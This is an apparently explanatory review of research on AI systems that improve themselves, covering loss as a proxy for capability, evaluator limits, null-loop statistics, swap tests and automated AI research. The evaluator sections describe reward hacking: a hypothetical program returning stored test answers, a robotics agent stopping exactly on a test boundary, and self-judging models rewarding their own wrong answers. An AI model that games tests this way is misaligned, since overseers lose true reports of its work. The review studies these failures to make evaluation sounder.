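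Some researchers describe general capability in terms of compression, because lowering a model's loss on a text is equivalent to storing that text in fewer bits (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, 2024). *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that the compression program gzip needs 2.58 bits per byte for Wikipedia text, while a language model trained on modest hardware needs 0.85. The researcher Jack Rae even called compression synonymous with intelligence in a 2023 talk, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) summarises.

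*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also provides some mathematical support. It proves that, for recurrent networks (an older design than the one behind most current models), minimising the loss on the next token is enough to make a model's longer continuations of a text hard for a program to tell from real ones. The result concerns resemblance to the training text, though, and a perfect imitation would include people's mistakes.

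The objection applies to autoresearch because its score, bits per byte, is a form of prediction loss. If lower loss brings broader ability, a loop that looks like a narrow search is improving a general-purpose model.

Much of the evidence supports this. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes trained with several methods of stretching limited data. Their benchmark results all fell on one curve when plotted against validation bits per byte. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) is a more demanding test because its researchers chose their training recipes by validation loss alone and ran no benchmarks until the end of the project. The improvements in loss carried over to benchmarks covering science questions and physical common sense.

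The accuracy gains from a lower loss can be modest. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which used models with 150 million weights, a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponded to only one or two percentage points of average accuracy. The overnight autoresearch run that VentureBeat described lowered the score by 0.028 bits per byte. If a token averages four bytes, that is about 0.08 in loss per token, which might be worth two or three points of average accuracy. This estimate is very rough because the models and texts were different.

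### Where the prediction-loss argument fails for tuning

Companies usually fine-tune a language model on more specialised data before using it. The settings that give the lowest loss in the first round of training may not give the best model after fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested this with weight decay, a hyperparameter that controls how much training shrinks the weights at each step. They trained models with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks.

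| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best weight decay for validation loss | Best weight decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A loop that keeps whatever lowers the validation loss would move toward the third column. In four of the five cases, it would end up with a worse model after fine-tuning, even though its rule for keeping changes was working as intended.

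Training for longer can cause the same problem. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models of electrical activity in the brain. Late in one model's training, its loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its score after fine-tuning dropped from 59.1% to 57.1%. Another model got worse on 16 of 23 tasks as its loss improved.

Changing the training data can also break the link between loss and capability. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows that models with the same average loss can differ considerably on benchmarks. It attributes this to the average weighting all tokens equally, even though some matter much more than others for a given skill. Loss is more reliable when the setup stays fixed. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuned models only with others that had the same base model, data and recipe, and found that lower loss went with higher quality on customers'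 tasks, though the correlations ranged widely, from −0.38 to −0.88.

The argument works for tuning when the score covers a wide range of text, the training data stays the same, and either the model needs no further training or someone checks it after that training. Autoresearch roughly meets these conditions. Its gains are probably general, but they are in the small model rather than the agent, and they are modest. Karpathy's 11% saving in training time is equivalent to about 12% more compute.

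Most loops in which an agent rewrites its own workflow score the agent on a set of tasks rather than on prediction loss. A set of programming exercises contains far less variety than a large collection of text.

### RecurSciBench

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSciBench*, directly measured how far gains on some tasks carry over to others. In November 2026 they tested four systems that learn from experience by changing their memory, tools, prompts or code. The benchmark uses data from physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and Earth and space science. It has 38 pairs of practice tasks and 20 separate modelling problems for the final test. Each pair contains a full modelling problem and a shorter data analysis question.

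Each system practised in six different ways: on all the modelling problems, on all the analysis questions, or on the modelling problems from one of the four fields. That produced 24 "evolved" versions. Xu and colleagues froze each version and compared it with the original system on the 20 test tasks, using up to three runs per task. They scored each result as

*e*(reference) ÷ (*e*(reference) + *e*(agent)),

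where *e* is the distance from a perfect result. An agent that matches the reference solution scores 0.5, and one with half the reference's error scores 0.67.

| System | Score before practice | Overall change in its six versions | Versions that improved overall | Test results that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 0.505 | +0.39% to +2.24% | 6 | 54 of 120 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 0.490 | −0.37% to +2.62% | 4 | 65 of 120 |
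| HyperAgents | 0.502 | −2.48% to +1.68% | 2 | 50 of 120 |
| SIA-H | 0.518 | −3.34% to −0.46% | 0 | 56 of 118 |

The overall changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and half of them were negative. Every version did worse than the original on at least eight of the 20 tasks.

That last figure is less bad than it sounds, because chance would make each version score lower on about ten tasks even if practice had made no difference. Across all the comparisons, 47% of results improved, which is close to a coin toss. SIA-H improved on a slightly larger share of tasks than EvoScientist did, although its average fell every time and EvoScientist's rose every time. Judging by the run-to-run variation that Xu and colleagues report, all 24 overall changes are smaller than two standard errors. The experiment therefore found neither clear general gain nor clear general harm.

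Some changes within a single field are too large to be luck. After practising on physics, HyperAgents fell from 0.499 to 0.481 on the life sciences, a drop of about five standard errors. It had stored the lesson that simple, smooth models beat complex ones on small scientific datasets. On a task to estimate chlorophyll in leaves, it applied this lesson by mixing a simple model into its predictions, and all three of its runs scored lower than any of the original system's three runs.

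Another version of HyperAgents had learned to submit the simplest of several nearly tied models to guard against overfitting. In one test task, it had to predict the carbon dioxide flux for every half-hour of a missing year, given the weather. There were only three years of training data, so the estimates of each model's accuracy were uncertain enough that many models counted as tied. In two of the three runs, HyperAgents submitted the historical average for each month and time of day, which ignores the weather.

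The lessons that transferred well were about method. On chemistry tasks, EvoScientist learned to make its own validation resemble the final test. It then applied this lesson to a physics problem about how a laminated material responds to force, which required predicting beyond the observed range. All three of its runs beat all three of the original's. None of EvoScientist's six versions had access to scores on the practice tasks' hidden data. SIA-H used those scores to revise itself, and its performance declined every time. With only four systems, this could easily be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if SIA-H had overfitted to the practice tasks.

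All four systems ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, a modest model whose weights stayed fixed. A stronger model might write better rules or notice when an old rule does not suit a new task, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. The practice was also brief. HyperAgents, for instance, generated four new versions of itself in each run, compared with 99 proposals in AIDE²'s main run.

### Why the evaluator limits the loop

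A loop can only select for differences that affect the score, so once every candidate gets full marks, a better one has no advantage over a worse one. Training on prediction loss does produce abilities that nobody tests for during training, but these are side effects, and a loop has no way to keep them if a later change destroys them without lowering the score. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, calls the test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past" in the university's *The Red Queen hypothesis*. Taken literally, that is too strong, because untested abilities can still appear.

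Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they never accept an invalid proof. Software tests come second, since a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. AI judges, which are only as good as their own understanding, come third, and a model's confidence in its own answers comes last. Chen and colleagues observe that the best self-improvement results come from systems that use the more reliable evaluators. They also describe an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which language models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly just reworded what they had. It rose again after a single round of outside verification.

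An imperfect evaluator also leads to reward hacking. The score of any candidate can be split into two parts:

measured score = real quality + the evaluator's error.

Suppose one program deserves a score of 70 and gets it. Another deserves 50 but scores 80 because it recognises the test cases and returns stored answers. The loop keeps the second program. Early in a search, there may be many ways to raise the score by improving the program. As these run out, a growing share of the changes that raise the score will do so without improving the program. Chen and colleagues cite research on reward models, which are AI judges used in training, in which real quality rose for a while and then fell as optimisation against the judge continued.

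A system can exploit a flaw in its evaluation without intending to cheat, as EURISKO's heuristic H59 showed. A capable agent is a greater risk because it can read the evaluation code and find its errors. Repeating a test removes lucky scores but doesn't correct for such a flaw, which favours the same candidate every time.

An AI judge is a particular problem when it is the same model that produced the work, because it has the same misconceptions in both roles. Chen and colleagues describe a self-confirming loop in which the model is most confident in some of its mistakes, rewards itself for them, and becomes more likely to repeat them.

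### Can the evaluator improve too?

The evaluator does not have to stay fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that improves its evaluators alongside its agents.

The system divides its search into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one AI evaluator stays frozen and grades all the agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the system produces new versions of the evaluator and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known correct verdicts, such as code changes that a project's maintainers accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, the version that did best on the anchor takes over, and the system deletes all the scores that depended on the old evaluator so that it never mixes two standards.

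The anchor prevents the evaluator from drifting far. If the system's estimate of each evaluator's accuracy *Q* is off by at most *η*, then

*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2*η*.

With estimates good to within one percentage point, a replacement can be at most two points worse than the evaluator it replaces.

The main test used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks. The DeepSWE tests still scored each agent, and the evolving evaluator added a review of the agent's code. At the low reasoning setting, the best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar system with a fixed evaluator and 68.8% for the model in a plain workflow. At the high reasoning setting, the advantage over the plain workflow shrank from 13.3 points to 2.7. Much of what the search found may therefore be a substitute for longer reasoning.

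The method matters more where no objective test exists. A scientific paper has no test suite, but a system can learn to review from records of which papers reviewers accepted. Iacob and colleagues found that the fixed-evaluator system's reviewer accepted AI-written papers between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. They then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer was about equally strict with both kinds and agreed with the recorded decisions 80% of the time. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by agents that learned to write under the new reviewers, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator system.

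No human read those papers, however, and the panel included the new system's own reviewer. In a similar experiment on mathematical proofs, the new system's best prover scored 4.33 out of 7, ahead of 4.07 for one that people had designed. That lead disappeared without the new system's own grader on the panel, when the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

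These results partly support the reply, since an evaluator can improve and agents can benefit from it. But the anchor is still fixed and comes from outside the loop, so the evaluator's test now sets the limit instead of the agent's. Iacob and colleagues recognise that a benchmark may also limit how good the evaluators can get. They hope to get past that limit by adding pressures such as the one against lenient reviewers, but people chose that pressure after noticing a particular bias.

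A further step is to have agents create new tests from scratch. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 design benchmarks for AI research agents and revise them over ten rounds to make them harder. An agent that only has to make others fail can easily cheat by setting impossible tasks, so the researchers required it to supply a working solution to each task, had AI judges look for faults, and tried the tasks on models that took no part in the loop. The judges caught one version whose files leaked the answers to the solvers.

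Without human direction, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0, which leaves almost no room to measure progress. Given a one-sentence instruction to test whether authors' replies resolve their reviewers' criticisms, the agent produced a benchmark on which the model scored 83.1. Detailed directions and hand-picked sources on the same subject lowered the score to 65.9. Detailed directions made less difference on a second subject, spotting research ideas that have already failed, where they lowered the score from 90.7 to 84.4.

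Only one run tested the agent without any direction, and in that run it also chose its own subject. The hand-picked sources may have helped as much as the directions did. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models become more capable. For now, their agent could carry out every step of making a benchmark, but it needed a person to tell it what was worth measuring to make the benchmark hard enough to be useful.

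## How can one test whether a system has become better at improving?

AIDE² produced research agents that did better on tasks outside its loop, but its ignition test could not show whether they had also become better at improving other agents. A rising benchmark score would not show this either, because an improver that stays the same can keep producing better systems for a long time. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) worked out which experiments would answer the question and counted how many researchers had run them.

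### Five claims

Chen, Zhu and Zheng separate five claims about self-improving systems. Each claim needs its own evidence, particularly an audit, which is a held-out test whose grader does not make the same mistakes as the judge inside the improvement loop.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one | An audited gain, with equal resources for both systems | A higher score inside the loop, or a count of accepted changes |
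| Accumulation | Performance rises from round to round | An audit of each round's system on the same tasks | An audit of the final system only |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when someone runs it again | At least two full runs from the same start, each audited | Repeated tests of one finished system |
| Improver gain | A later improver makes better successors than an earlier one | Both improvers start from the same system with the same budget, and an audit compares the results | A better product, a longer run, or permission to edit the improver |
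| Compounding | The improver gains themselves grow | Several such comparisons over a stated period, with the total cost | A few rounds of rising scores |

A loop whose improver never changes can satisfy the first three claims, and many useful systems are of this kind. A claim can also be true when one before it is false. For example, a later improver could be better than an earlier one even if the system it worked on got worse in some rounds.

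Two of the cases that Chen, Zhu and Zheng collected show why the audits matter. In one, a robotics loop ran for 123 rounds and kept only changes that passed its tests, but the robot never completed the target task. Part of the test checked whether the robot had come within a set distance of a point, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the boundary. In the other, a model that interprets heart traces improved over three rounds, with its error rate on the data that guided the loop falling from 39.6% to 21.3%. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when three of the seven got worse. An audit of only the final model would have shown a large gain, but not that most of it came from the first round.

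### A loop that improves nothing

Chen, Zhu and Zheng use what they call a null loop to show how much progress a loop would appear to make if none of its changes helped. The null loop scores an initial system and then a series of proposals that are all exactly as good as the initial system. Each measured score is the true quality plus a random error, and the loop accepts a proposal whenever its score beats the best so far.

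By the time the loop has scored proposal number *i*, it has seen *i* + 1 scores, counting the initial one. It accepts the proposal only if that score is the highest of them all. Since the systems are equally good, each score is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of acceptance is 1/(*i* + 1). With 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

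The loop also reports a gain. Its final score is the highest of 100 random draws, while the initial score was a single draw. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the expected difference is

2.51 × *σ*.

If a system's score typically varies by two points between runs, the null loop will report an improvement of about five points, but an audit would find no improvement on average. The problem grows slowly with the number of proposals. The null loop accepts about 2.9 of 25 proposals and 6.5 of 1,000.

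These figures assume that the errors are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, and that the loop never retests the version it holds. Real loops usually score every candidate on the same tasks, so tasks that inflate one candidate's score tend to inflate the next one's. If all the errors were identical, the null loop would accept nothing. A real loop also makes some harmful proposals, which are seldom accepted, and it may require a minimum gain before accepting a change. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore present the null loop as a reference point, not as an upper limit on false progress.

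A null loop is still a useful comparison for the loops described earlier. In its main run, AIDE² accepted seven of 99 proposals. A null loop would accept seven or more of 99 in about one run in nine, so the count alone is weak evidence that the changes helped. The results on outside benchmarks are much stronger evidence. Autoresearch kept 15 changes in its first 83 experiments, while a null loop would have kept about four, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the 15, although it does explain the random seed.

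Retests in Athanor, a system that automates the later stages of model training, provide direct evidence of the same effect. Its researchers retested 23 candidates that had come out best, and 19 had scored higher on the first test than they averaged on later ones. Without a selection effect, about half would have.

### Guarding against lucky changes

A held-out test is the simplest protection. Researchers can also run the same loop with shuffled feedback, so that its choices carry no information, and measure the apparent gain. A third option is a stricter rule for accepting changes.

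*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) takes the third approach with a method called REUSE. The current system and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and only the tasks on which their results differ count. Suppose they differ on 12 tasks and the candidate does better on 10. If the systems were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the candidate would occur about 1.9% of the time, so the change looks convincing by itself. But a loop makes many comparisons. If the chance of accepting any false improvement is limited to 5% over a whole run, and that limit is divided equally among 99 comparisons, each comparison has an error limit of about 0.05%. The candidate would then have to do better on all 12 tasks. REUSE divides the overall limit in a more complicated way, because which candidates the loop tries later depends on which it accepted earlier.

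Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that in live experiments REUSE reduced the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero. But any rule this strict will also reject many small, real improvements unless the loop has many test tasks.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) shows that even a hidden test loses its statistical guarantee when the loop reuses it, because every decision to accept or reject a change already depends on that test. The paper's method draws fresh tasks for each comparison and counts rejected candidates against the allowance too.

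Fresh tasks do not help if the audit's grader has the same bias as the judge inside the loop. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write the resulting error as

audited gain − true gain = *λ* × rise in the judge's bias, on average,

where *λ* is the degree to which the grader shares the bias. Suppose a loop learns to write more confident answers, which earns it ten undeserved points from its own judge. A grader that is half as easily impressed will report five points of progress that did not happen. In one experiment they cite, a model's own judge approved 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges built on other companies' models also accepted many of the wrong answers.

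### Why one run cannot show a better improver

Even with a perfect audit, it is hard to tell whether the improver has become better, because the system and its improver usually change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver will gain 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B, perhaps because B has a fault that is easy to repair. If an earlier improver worked on A and a later one worked on B, the later one would produce a larger gain even if it were no better at improving systems.

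| | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 | Not tried |
| Later improver | Not tried | 0.8 |

The recorded gains rise from 0.1 to 0.8, even though the two improvers are equally good. Either one would gain 0.1 from the first system and 0.8 from the second, so the empty cells would contain 0.8 and 0.1. The record would be the same if the later improver gained 0.8 from either system and the earlier one gained 0.1 from either, so the two cases can't be distinguished from this run. Matching the systems' scores doesn't help, because A and B already have the same score.

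An improver could also get better in every round and still produce smaller and smaller gains, because the remaining improvements become harder to find as a system approaches the best performance its model allows. Someone who looked only at the gains could wrongly conclude that the improver was not getting better.

More runs of the same kind will not help if each system always comes with the same improver. Let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the gain that improver *I* makes from system *s*, and suppose the system determines its improver, so that *I* = *φ*(*s*). Then every observation has the form *g*(*s*, *φ*(*s*)). Learning whether another improver *I*′ would do better requires measuring *g*(*s*, *I*′), which the loop never does. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that any amount of such data is compatible with an improver that makes no difference. Real loops have some randomness, so the same system may occasionally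 meet different improvers, but a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits comes close to giving each system only one.

### The swap test

A swap test fills in an empty cell of the table. Researchers make two copies of one saved system, and the earlier improver works on one copy while the later improver works on the other, with the same budget. An audit then compares the two results. In the example, both improvers would gain 0.1 from A, so the apparent eightfold advantage would disappear. AIDE²'s ignition test has this design.

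Researchers have to decide which parts belong to the system and which to the improver. For robots, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that both copies of the robot should start with the same controller and memory, while the code that updates the robot, and any notes about how to update it, move with the improver. They also suggest running the test either with the same recorded data for both improvers, which shows how well each one uses experience, or with each gathering its own data, which also shows how well it chooses what to try. The same distinction applies to software agents, since an improver may succeed by running better experiments or by interpreting the results better.

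Mistakes about this boundary can spoil a test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected two comparisons that at first looked like swap tests. In the SwarmRSI system, the later improver carried parts of earlier solutions into the new tasks. In a Hyperagents experiment, the agent that solved the tasks was transferred along with the agent that made the changes, so the starting points differed. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) describes a more direct measure from Hyperagents, improvement@*k*. A frozen improver receives a common starting agent and produces up to *k* candidates. The candidate that does best on a validation set is selected, and its gain on a separate test is the improver's score.

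Under the definition in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a successor can qualify by producing a larger improvement or by reaching the same improvement with less work. The second option matters near a ceiling, where two improvers may reach the same result in different amounts of time, as seemed to happen in AIDE²'s ignition test. The definition also requires evidence that some part of the earlier system helped to produce the successor, which researchers can test by replacing that part and comparing the results. Without this requirement, a system that engineers had improved by hand would qualify.

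The result of a swap test is specific to the starting system the researchers chose. An improver might be excellent at repairing a crude agent but no help with a polished one. Averaging results over several starting systems is therefore safer, as long as the researchers choose those systems beforehand.

The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference as large as the typical variation between runs takes about 16 runs of each improver, and detecting a difference half that size takes about 64. AIDE²'s ignition test had three runs of each.

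### Frozen improvers and plain search

Researchers often run a different experiment, running the loop once with an improver that can change and once with one that stays fixed, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's control. This shows whether letting the improver change over a whole run gives better results, which helps people decide how to build such a system.

It is weaker evidence that the later improver is better than the earlier one, because the two runs soon contain different systems. Suppose the loop with the changing improver happens to reach B early, while the other loop stays at A. The first will then gain 0.8 and the second 0.1, even if every change to the improver was useless. Repeating the runs would average out luck, but it would not remove the difference if changing the improver reliably led to systems like B for some other reason, such as greater variety. Letting the improver change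 would then help, even though no later improver would be better than the first when both started from the same system.

Another common experiment compares the whole loop with plain search at equal cost. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two simple search methods. One asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, then asks for more and repeats. Both methods were competitive with elaborate systems such as ShinkaEvolve, which has dozens of settings.

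A loop can improve a great deal on its starting point and still do no better than plain search that uses the same resources to draw more samples. But beating plain search would not show that the improver had got better, because a loop with a good fixed improver could do that too. The comparison also depends on which resources are held equal, since two methods that each make 100 proposals may use very different amounts of tokens, training and time.

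### What 90 studies tested

To find out how often researchers run these experiments, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a preprint archive for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 papers posted up to 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. In 114 of the papers, the researchers ran an improvement loop and evaluated it, and in 90 of those they called their own system recursively self-improving.

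| Evidence | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Any test that went at least partly beyond the loop's own tasks | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| A test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A comparison at matched cost with a method that does not improve itself | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Two or more full runs of the loop, each audited | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A control with random or missing feedback | 17 of 90 (19%) |
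| Audits during the run, among studies claiming accumulation | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| A swap test at matched cost, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Most of the researchers who claimed a better improver ran a related experiment. Besides the four matched swap tests, three studies used a common starting point without stating that the budgets were equal. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one. Nine made some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator, and three made none. The new method did better in 22 of the 23 studies with a comparison. However, running more of the same experiments would not show whether a system has become better at improving, because most of them test something else.

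The figure for repeated runs is low because a full run may involve training many models, so running it twice doubles a large bill. In 73% of the studies, the researchers reported a single run or did not say how many they had done. A single run can show that the final product is better, if the audit is sound, but it can't show that the loop would succeed again.

The percentages are approximate because an AI assistant first classified the papers, and no person checked most of its answers outside a random sample of 30 papers. A person classified the sampled papers without seeing the assistant's answers. A third reader then settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answer came from whom, siding with the person 174 times and with the assistant three times. The final answers replaced the assistant's for the sampled papers. Overall, the assistant's first answers matched the final ones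 81% of the time.

The errors mostly made the studies look better than they were. Among the 22 sampled papers that called their own systems recursively self-improving, 45% had tested on tasks not used for selection, compared with 60% in the full count, and 14% had audited repeat runs, compared with 22%. The 60% figure is therefore probably too high, but in both sets of figures, testing on unused tasks was much more common than audited repeat runs.

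The count of swap tests is more trustworthy because a second coder separately examined every study that claimed a better improver. The two coders agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases, and on whether a study had made a proper comparison at all in 72%. Half of the disagreements on the second question were only about whether the budgets matched. The statistical uncertainty is also wide because there are just 26 studies, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng give a range of 6% to 34% for the 15% figure.

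The search also missed researchers who study the same thing under another name. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 20 well-known systems chosen by another survey, only two of which were in their own collection. Researchers had claimed a better improver for eight of them, and only STOP had a matched swap test. The census covers only what researchers reported, so the other systems may have become better improvers, but for most of them nobody has published the experiment needed to find out.

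### MetaRSI and the evidence for compounding

The four matched swap tests vary in quality. STOP's later improvers helped with GPT-4 but not with weaker models. In another test, a single model solved the tasks, judged the answers and redesigned the workflow. Its scores rose when AI judges graded the answers but fell on two benchmarks with executable tests, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. A third examined a learned method for updating the skills of a program that draws.

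The fourth, MetaRSI, has the clearest result. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, built it around an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The system can write new training data, edit the model's workflow, or train the model's weights. A scheduler decides which of these changes to make next and can rewrite the instructions for making each kind. After each complete run on a fixed budget, called a term, a "meta agent" reviews what worked and revises the scheduler's instructions. The Qwen model fills all these roles, so no stronger model acts as a teacher.

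The first term raised the average score on four benchmarks from 40.0 to 50.9. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the resulting system. The original improver worked on one copy, and the improver that the meta agent had revised worked on the other, with the same budget and sealed tests. Averaged over five runs, the original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2.

The revised improver was ahead on all four benchmarks. Its lead ranged from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, to 3.3 points, or about two problems, on a set of 60 competition mathematics problems. The consistency is encouraging, but the four results are not independent evidence because they come from the same improvers working on the same starting system.

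This is good evidence that the revised improver works better from one starting point, but it is less clear how general the gain is. The meta agent revised the improver after seeing a full term of work on these same benchmarks, so the new instructions may contain lessons specific to them. A swap test on a different model and different benchmarks would show whether the improver had become better at improving systems in general.

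Tan and colleagues also ran both versions for five terms. One kept the original improver, while the other received a revision after every term. The table shows how many points each added to the average score.

| Term | Original improver | Improver revised after each term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total | 20.7 | 26.2 |

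Tan and colleagues call this compounding because the gap between the two totals widened every term, reaching 5.5 points. But the gains on both paths shrank quickly. The extra gain from revising the improver also fell, from 2.3 points in term 2 to 0.7 in term 5, but the revised improver's gain rose from about one and a half times the original's to twice as much. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore ask researchers who claim compounding to state which quantity is supposed to grow.

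These figures don't settle the matter, because only term 2 was a swap test. From term 3 on, the two improvers were working on different systems, as happens in any comparison of a changing improver with a frozen one. The shrinking gains don't show that the improver had stopped getting better, since the same model with the same number of weights may have had less left to gain. Finding out would require saving the system after each term and running the original improver and every later version from that same point. The improvement would be compounding, in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's sense, if each new version beat the last by a growing margin.

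MetaRSI also has a fixed outer layer, since nothing revises the meta agent's own instructions. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review of robot learning, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) set two requirements for recursion. First, what a system retains from earlier improvements must make its next revision better. Second, the improver must use what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. MetaRSI's swap test relates mainly to the first requirement. Luo and colleagues found no robotics study that had isolated a gain from recursion, and they propose an experiment with two rounds. One could test the second requirement by having the original and revised improvers each write a new improver, then running the two new ones from the same starting system.

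## Can agents do the parts of AI research that are not tuning?

MetaRSI's meta agent wrote better instructions for making improvements, but people had already chosen the benchmarks, the budget and the goal. An AI that designed its own successor would also have to decide what to work on, think of new methods and recognise when an approach had failed. In 2026 several groups tested agents on these parts of research. The agents could do most of the engineering and often did very well when a program scored each attempt. They did much worse when asked for a new training method or a publishable paper.

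### Five parts of research

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A coarser division into five parts is enough to show what work a tuning loop leaves out.

| Part of research | Example | Who does it in autoresearch |
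|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding to study why models forget earlier training | A person |
| Inventing a method | Devising a new rule for updating the weights | The agent, within one training script |
| Designing a test | Deciding which data and comparisons would settle the question | A person |
| Running the test | Writing the code, fixing errors, training the model | The agent |
| Judging the result | Deciding whether a gain is real and whether to continue | A fixed rule keeps or rejects each change, and the agent picks the next one |

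Autoresearch automates almost all the work of running tests, but it automates invention only when an idea fits in the script and improves results within five minutes.

The AI researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected this pattern. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

It is less clear how much the ideas matter. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Contestants have achieved a 31-fold speed-up, and METR attributes about 21-fold of that to shallow or moderate changes. One contestant gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library. Deeper ideas also appeared throughout the contest, including Muon, a new method of updating weights that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. Anthropic similarly argues that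 "eureka" moments such as the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But shallow changes often depend on deep ones, as the switch to FlexAttention depended on someone having built it.

### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents three results that bear on research ability, and each tests a different part of it.

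Claude made a small training program run 52 times faster, a task that tests the ability to run experiments and, to some extent, to invent. The measurement is objective, but the speed-up depends partly on how slow the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that Claude makes research 52 times faster.

The second experiment, from April 2026, gave agents more freedom. They worked on a problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. A method's score is the share of this gap that it recovers:

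(method's result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

Anthropic reports that its agents recovered 97% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, while two human researchers recovered 23%. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the agents' method would reach 79.4% and the researchers' 64.6%. The researchers worked for about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, probably about ten times as long, and used about $18,000 of computing.

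The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, which goes well beyond adjusting a learning rate. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so the agents could always measure their progress. Their result also "didn't transfer cleanly" to models the size of those Anthropic sells. The agents may have found methods that suited the small models and the particular test, as any search can. Human ideas often fail at larger scale too, so a fair comparison would also test the researchers' methods on larger models.

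The third result is about judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments from work sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating an open-ended problem with Claude, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour. Various Claude models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5's was judged better in 51% of comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

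The selection of moments favours the models, because every moment came from a session in which the researcher had gone wrong. A model could win many of these comparisons just by proposing something different. The judge was also a Claude model, and it knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison, and it uses the researchers' choices as a baseline for measuring progress between models. The rise from 51% to 64% amounts to about 17 moments, which is encouraging but not strong evidence. A better test would include moments at which the researcher had chosen well, to see how often the model would have sent the work in a worse direction.

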